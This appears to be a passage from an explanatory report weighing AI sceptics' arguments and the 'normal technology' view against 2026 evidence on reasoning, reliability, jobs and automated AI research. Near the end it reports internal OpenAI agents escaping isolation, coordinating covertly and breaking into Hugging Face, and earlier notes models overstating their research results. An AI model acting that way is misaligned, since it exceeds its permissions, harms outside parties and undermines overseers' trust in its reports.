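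A system may also recover without redoing anything, if a mistake doesn't ruin everything that follows. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of going off track and, once off track, a 20 per cent chance of getting back. In the long run it will be on track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time, however long the answer. Miranda proposes testing whether this kind of model or LeCun's formula better fits real systems with checkers. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed* argued similarly, though informally, that a model that reasons step by step can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and finish with the right answer.

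Later evidence suggests that models can recover from their errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55 per cent correctly with its reasoning switched off, and 84 per cent when it first wrote about 3,500 tokens of reasoning per question. If each extra token only added another chance of error, the longer answers should have been less accurate.

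A larger model, Gemini 4 Neon, wrote almost 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question and was right 97 per cent of the time. LeCun's formula gives that result only if the model makes about one error in every 300,000 tokens. At that rate, a text would have to run to some 210,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, before its chance of being flawless fell to a half. So either models recover from their errors or they make extremely few. LeCun's argument still has force where neither the model nor anyone else can tell a wrong step from a right one.

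### What text leaves out

LeCun also argues that language is the easy part of intelligence. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself anywhere. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese press report, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences. But he thinks most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language.

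He therefore wants researchers to build "world models", systems that learn physical laws and cause and effect and use that knowledge to predict the results of their own actions. In a Paris lecture, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI also needs consistent memory, planning and reasoning.

LeCun supports this by comparing the amount of data used to train language models with the amount a child takes in through the eyes, a calculation IT之家 reported in November 2026. The largest models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes per second, so the child has already seen slightly more than 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will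 never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's calculation used to give the child a much larger lead. In 2024 he put the optic nerve's capacity at about 20 megabytes per second, which gave the four-year-old dozens of times as much data as a language model. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checked his figures and found another estimate of about two megabytes per second, which he now uses. It also noted that the data probably contains several orders of magnitude less information than its size suggests, presumably because one moment of vision looks much like the next.

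The comparison also conflicts with the claim that models need far more data than people. That claim is clearly true of text, as LeCun estimated in 2024 that a person would need 170,000 years to read what a model trains on. But if vision counts, the child has had as much raw data as the model, just of a different kind. That difference is a weaker objection to current methods, because the leading models already process images as well as text and developers can add video.

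The teenage driver is better evidence that machines learn inefficiently, even though the teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving about. This inefficiency matters more in some subjects than others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can easily check millions of practice attempts, whereas a robot's attempts are slow and may break something. The need for huge amounts of data may therefore be a serious obstacle in robotics but only an expense in mathematics and programming.

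LeCun has begun to offer experimental support for his alternative. On 29 October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero released a study in which, they said, a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes it as possible proof that size does not determine a language model's quality. Such a result would be evidence that scaling is not the only route to understanding the world, but it would not show that language models cannot reach that understanding too, or that LeCun's method will produce a useful household robot.

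### Do benchmarks measure memory?

Another common objection is that high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, don't measure what people think they do. The questions and answers often end up on the web and then in training data, so a model that seems to be working out an answer may be recalling it. Even when the questions are new, a model may do well because it was trained on many similar ones, and its skill may not extend much further. LeCun argued in the 2024 interview that developers can prepare a model for perhaps 80 per cent of what people will ask, but the remaining questions are so varied that the system ends up as "a giant lookup table".

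One way to test whether a model is reciting a familiar answer is to alter a well-known question. Models do still make this mistake, but it is now fairly rare. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and found that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or had accepted a false premise. Fewer than one answer in ten was wrong, so these mistakes occurred in under 1 per cent of all answers, even though the team had chosen questions that models tended to get wrong.

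Open problems are an even better test, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. AI solved many of them in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede list some of the best known in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. In October, it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

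One of the October results disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which much of theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be true. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like 2 to the power of *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* increases, that exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

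Neither company's algorithm will speed up anyone's software. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow added in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman. These limits on the theorem's usefulness hardly bear on whether the model that found it was reasoning.

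In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, jokingly borrowed the title of the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, then had to explain the joke to readers who thought he was belittling the models.

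The proof is also an extreme case of error correction. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the odds against a flawless proof would have been about 36 million to one. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the mistakes Alpöge and Claude made did not end up in the final proof.

This record shows that models do more than recite what they have memorised. A weaker version of the claim that their skill is narrow still holds, and Marcus (2026) makes it well in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. It also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine, business and robotics have no equivalent, and their problems rarely have answers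 that a computer can verify.

His point about human guidance applies much less to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because Claude found the core of Anthropic's refutation on its own. His point about checking is stronger, and some people who fear AI more than he does accept much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may cause human extinction. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. So the disagreement is largely about how much important work has results that a machine can test. A lot of programming does, and by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

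De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. This may be a good reason for mathematicians to be dissatisfied, but it is a view about what mathematics is for, and someone could accept it and still expect AI to match people at most tasks within a few years.

### Failures on easy questions

The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from *Humanity's First Exam*. Its typical questions involve counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, or naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, rather than advanced mathematics. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four slightly different versions, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version four times.

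The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but the average for getting all 16 tries right was only 86 per cent. The table shows five of the 18 models, including two pairs of older and newer versions.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
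| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score rose from 55 to 98 per cent in maths and algorithms, but only from 67 to 70 per cent in vision. A model can find a slip in its arithmetic by rereading its work, but reasoning for longer doesn't help if it has miscounted the objects in an image.

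GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were also far from independent. If it had an unrelated 2.2 per cent chance of failing on each try, it would get all 16 tries right about 70 per cent of the time. It managed 92 per cent because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. This makes the model more dependable on everything else, but it also makes those few errors hard to fix by trying again. Given four attempts at a question, the model got at least one right 97.9 per cent of the time, against 97.8 per cent for a single attempt.

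These figures exaggerate how unreliable models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 91 per cent of the original versions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 tries right. But people and models make different kinds of mistakes. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, while models did the opposite.

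*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in the models, using 2,876 visual questions that its researchers built around what people find easy. So the visual gap is probably not just a product of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions.

LeCun could fairly cite all this to support his view that seeing is harder for machines than language. But the gap is closing quickly. Claude Fable's 16-try vision score doubled from version 5.1 to version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score was 16 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. However, the test did not cover acting in the physical world, which is much harder than recognising objects in still pictures.

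### Earlier booms

Governments and companies have twice cut their spending on AI, in the 1970s and around 1990, after researchers promised far more than they delivered. Computer scientists call these periods "AI winters". Before each winter, programs had done something that seemed to require intelligence, and enthusiasts assumed that the same methods would soon handle the other tasks that seemed to require it. But the methods worked only on small or carefully restricted problems.

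Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He calls Deep Blue an amazing use of brute force that "didn’t generalize to all that much else".

The comparison holds in one respect, because chess, like formal mathematics, has exact rules that a computer can apply by itself. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while the systems that now prove theorems belong to families of models that also write software, answer legal questions and describe pictures. The earlier booms are a good reason to distrust confident extrapolation from one success, but a weaker reason to expect this boom to end the same way, since there were only a few and their technology was so different.

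### The sceptics' record

In October 2023 LeCun (2023) wrote on Twitter that autoregressive models had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities", and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not fix this. Taken literally, this prediction is hard to refute, because developers both enlarged the models and got them to reason at length before answering. But he was replying to people who thought language models were approaching human-level AI, and those people were much closer to the truth about mathematical reasoning.

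In his March 2024 interview, LeCun complained that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people think longer about harder problems. He predicted that many systems would be able to plan their answers within a few years, but that their design would be "extremely different" from autoregressive models. He was right that models needed to spend more computation on harder problems. But the reasoning models that followed do this largely by writing more tokens before they answer, a much smaller change than the one he predicted.

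In September 2025 Yann LeCun was still telling an audience at New York University that autoregressive models were "doomed", PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reported. A language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis fourteen months later.

Other predictions have held up better. LeCun's argument about the physical world implied that robots and self-driving cars would lag far behind chatbots, and they have. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and the events of 2026 fit that prediction well. In general, the sceptics did well when they named a kind of task that would remain hard, and badly when they said that a language model could not reason because of how it was built.

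Many other people also underestimated the pace of progress. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. But when someone at dinner the night before the announcement suggested that a proof was still several years away, Aaronson told them not to be sure of such things any more.

LeCun has kept his conclusion but changed the emphasis of his argument. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reported that in July 2026 he acknowledged that these models could pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" with real signals such as those from industrial sensors. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, disagreed with him in a debate covered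 by The Decoder and defended the potential of the current architecture.

This narrower position is easier to defend. If language models never learn to handle the physical world, they will not match people at most tasks, because so much human work is physical, but they could still do a large share of the world's programming, mathematics and office work. Doubt about human-level AI is therefore no longer enough by itself to doubt that AI will have drastic consequences soon. Marcus's remaining objections are mainly practical. He thinks current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many applications, or profitable enough to justify what companies are spending on it.

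## Why do some expect even very capable AI to change society slowly?

A researcher can expect AI to become extremely capable and still think society will have decades to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They present slow diffusion under human control as the median outcome but give no probability for it.

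*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. It tells readers who became more favourable to the original essay after a disappointing OpenAI release that they may have misunderstood it. On this view, neither a poor model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the thesis. An event such as an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis would therefore weaken the thesis much less than it would weaken the claim that language models cannot reason.

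### Four stages

The original essay separates invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from adoption and diffusion. Narayanan later used a four-stage version in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul on 9 July 2026. Normal Tech's transcript illustrates the stages with software engineering.

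First, models get better at writing code. Companies then build them into coding agents, which can edit files and test programs on their own. During early adoption, users learn what works. Many programmers at first accepted whatever the model wrote, but have since become more careful. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations restructure around the technology. Narayanan speculates that companies might one day write their own software instead of buying it. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely started, even in software.

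Each stage is slow for its own reasons, and a better model doesn't remove any of them by itself. A product has to cope with rare situations, which is why self-driving cars took so much longer than their developers expected. Prospect also mentions the pair's work on hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in real use. Early adoption is slow because people need time to learn new habits. Adaptation may need new laws or agreement among organisations with different interests, and sometimes it hardly happens at all. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

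Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. A factory used to have one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who just replaced the steam engine with an electric one gained little. The larger gains came from putting power wherever it was needed and laying out the factory around an assembly line, which also meant changing how firms hired and trained workers. This took about 40 years.

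Factory owners had to replace buildings and heavy machinery, whereas a software company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but distinguish between releasing a model and people adopting it. They note in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI seems to spread faster than it does because people must keep deciding whether to use each new feature.

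These figures describe an earlier period, and spending has grown very quickly since. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Revenue is a better measure of use than the number of people with access, because customers don't usually keep paying for something they don't use. This growth is good evidence that early adoption is fast, but it doesn't show how much customers have reorganised their work.

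### Capability, power and resilience

The framework also depends on distinguishing capability from power. A system's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task and the necessary tools. Its power is what it can bring about in the world, which also depends on permissions, money, equipment, laws and other people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI might invent a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, for example, but testing the drug could still take thousands of patients and more than a decade.

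They apply similar reasoning to safety, arguing that people can keep control of AI systems, even ones with imperfect goals, by limiting what those systems may do. In the guide, they say that this doesn't seem particularly hard or require a scientific breakthrough. They present this argument separately from the one about slow diffusion, and a reader can accept either without the other.

Slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, such as someone using AI to break into a hospital's computers. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adapt. The danger from misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand the attacks that succeed.

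They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Against cyberattacks, this means using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, power grids and small government agencies before criminals do. They note that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws, and that defenders came to rely on these tools even though anyone could download them. Against biological weapons, resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

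By contrast, they think restrictions on developing or releasing models would gain a few months at most, because competitors soon catch up. Such restrictions also burden companies that have not caused the harm, and may bypass the normal lawmaking process. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, describes a further reason, which is that safety laws written now for AGI would probably aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference summarize the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

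But resilience depends on the same slow institutions that delay adoption, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the necessary funding and coordination. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. The more slowly society adapts, the riskier it is to rely on adaptation as the main defence. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a defence based on restriction will eventually fail, and will fail worse if nobody has prepared. This is a good reason to build resilience, but a much weaker reason not to use restrictions to gain time for building it. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access may help in the short run.

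### How reliable are AI agents?

Companies that hesitate to adopt AI may have noticed that it fails unpredictably. Narayanan's group at Princeton therefore set out to measure reliability separately from ability, which ordinary benchmarks don't do. Suppose two AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, both score 70 per cent on a benchmark. One always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company can give it those and keep the rest. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so the company has to check everything it does.

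Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defined twelve metrics to capture such differences. For the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, find the share of runs *p* in which the agent succeeds, and calculate

(2*p* − 1)²,

which they average over all tasks. The result for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent in the example above scores 1. The second scores 0.16, although with only five runs per task, luck would raise its measured score to about 0.33 on average.

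Other metrics measure how robust the agent is to small changes, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and how serious its mistakes are. The team tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA had 165 tasks that required browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulated customer service for an airline. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

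Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and afterwards asked the models how confident they were. In his keynote, Narayanan said accuracy had "shot up dramatically" over about 24 months, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The models' confidence moved much closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it became no better a guide to which answers were wrong. Most models handled broken tools well, but some still failed when the same instruction was reworded. Larger models were also often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

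The overall score probably understates the improvement that matters to users. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and two thirds of the consistency component measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. An agent that always succeeded, but by different routes, would lose points. An auditor might care about this, but most customers wouldn't. Several robustness scores were also close to their maximum, so they had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and that two benchmarks, each with one software setup, represent a narrow range of work.

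Newer models may also break the pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor much more in getting every try right than in getting a single try right. That test had models answer questions rather than take actions, so it doesn't refute the Princeton results. But it shows that reliability can improve faster than accuracy when accuracy is already high.

An AI agent needs to be more reliable when no person checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a worker. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, automated or suitable for high-stakes work, but only two of the three at once. He expects agents that work with people to remain more successful than agents that replace them.

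### Software and jobs

Programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly, so software is a good place to look for the gap between what AI can do and the effect it has. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

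Narayanan's explanation is that writing code was never the main bottleneck. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and answer for. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work, and this is the only part that AI is compressing. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of

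1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* at one third, even instant coding would raise output by only half. An increase of 180 per cent in coding speed, which makes *k* equal to 2.8, would raise it by about 27 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the study. The match is partly luck, because coding activity is not the same as coding speed and releases vary in size. The argument would fail if AI learned to plan, test and maintain software as well, because the limit disappears as *s* approaches one.

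Narayanan also doubts that AI is destroying jobs. When his group looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs, every one was under financial pressure and had another reason to cut staff. He also cites occupations that survived automation. Cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, which still needed tellers. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would soon be almost extinct. By his account, the number of translators has stayed roughly the same, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago.

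A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US is harder to reconcile with slow change. As Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to companies not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. A study of layoffs, like the one Narayanan relies on, would not detect this lack of hiring.

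AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, well before companies had agents that could do much office work. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. But if AI accounts for even half the gap, white-collar work will have changed faster than a process lasting decades would suggest. The report can't establish how much AI contributed, because it shows only a departure from a trend, not the cause.

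### Would self-improving AI break the pattern?

Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, possibly from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any milestone a company reaches in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

He thinks people confuse four things, none of which implies any of the others: AI that builds its own successor, AI that resembles human intelligence in every respect, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Existing models are good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people make them reliable, connect them to other systems and change the rules on their use. Superintelligence might run into limits that no amount of thinking can remove. For example, nobody can predict the weather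 precisely a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow too quickly.

"AI that builds its own successor" could mean very different things. At one extreme, a model might suggest thousands of small changes to its own design and keep those that raise its test scores. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine process of adjusting a model's settings. He expects it to make models faster and more efficient, because a computer can check such improvements. At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He doubts that this is near, because nobody knows how to test for creativity.

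The mathematical results of late 2026 weaken this last argument. Nobody can score an idea's originality, but developers can train for creativity indirectly wherever good ideas lead to testable results, which is partly true of AI research.

### AI research as a test case

The slow institutions also matter least inside AI companies. A company that builds a coding agent can use it the same day, without asking a regulator or retraining a sceptical profession. Adoption there has been very fast. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

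More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, as the figures on software releases show. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence about the pace of progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data on models, computing power and staff. METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

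The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year.

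Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is still the best evidence against the idea that AI's effects must be slow everywhere. But it fits the framework better than it may seem to, because Narayanan predicted rapid gains on tasks a computer can verify, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

OpenAI's results are just as uneven. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent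 in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed three quarters of the time when writing complex code to run finished models.

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

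Small gains in speed could still build on one another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's doubling implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, so tripling that rate requires nine times as much labour.

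Cotra allows for uncertainty about these inputs, which gives a range of four to nine, and then raises her estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Using METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of two gives only about three times as much labour, before any allowance for harder discoveries. People also judge their own speed poorly. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* describes an experiment where early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, although they believed they were working faster. Today's tools are far better, but there is still reason to distrust such impressions.

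Bottlenecks may also limit the speed-up. A commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that if work other than coding used to take half of researchers' time and nothing can substitute for it, then better coding can at most double their useful output. The speed-up therefore depends largely on how many of the remaining tasks AI takes over.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI took over every task in AI research. They use a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth in AI's research labour with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, and each round of improvement comes faster than the last if it is above 1. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months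 of full automation.

Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited available data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. They don't know whether experiments do have to grow this way. They also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The group, which includes Hinton, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agrees with Narayanan that these limits could matter, but thinks it dangerous to count on them.

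Academics seem more doubtful than people at AI companies about automating AI research. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in about August 2025, including nine academics and seven researchers at frontier companies. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one PhD student thought language models couldn't come up with the ideas that change a field.

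Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but more, mostly academics, were not very worried about it. Field's team interviewed few people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews can't show how common each opinion is. The interviews also took place before almost all the evidence from 2026. But fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch AI's experiment suggests they have been right so far.

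### What the critics dispute

*AI 2027* presents the best-known view opposed to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and surpasses people during 2027. Both men have debated its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. They credit him with uncannily accurate forecasts in 2021 of how the technology would develop, and say he conceded in one discussion that his forecasts of its social effects had been much worse. His record gives some support to both sides, since he was right that capabilities would advance quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that social change does not automatically follow.

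Scott Alexander, a blogger and another author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that their essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. They answered that it would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. But they accept in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is probably their most important concession, since AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

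Alexander also sees no reason to think evolution brought human abilities such as forecasting close to the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends less on biology than on learning and tools, including AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reply works only while a person still adds something to what the AI could do alone, and in chess, which they treat as an exception, a person now adds very little.

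Other critics think the word "normal" hides how much change Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI advisers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion can be slow, but complains that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The two reply that they have never called the impact small. They describe their core claim, that AI affects society through a long chain of human decisions, as so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. That claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that the chain will take decades to play out. The evidence on jobs and AI research can test that timescale.

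Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so policymakers can concentrate on deployment and worry less about the pace of development. Chan and colleagues describe a case that doesn't fit this view, because the harm occurred during development, before any customer had adopted the AI. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. Tighter limits on the agents' access might have prevented the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of control, but OpenAI would have needed it during development.

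## Why put present harms before future catastrophe?

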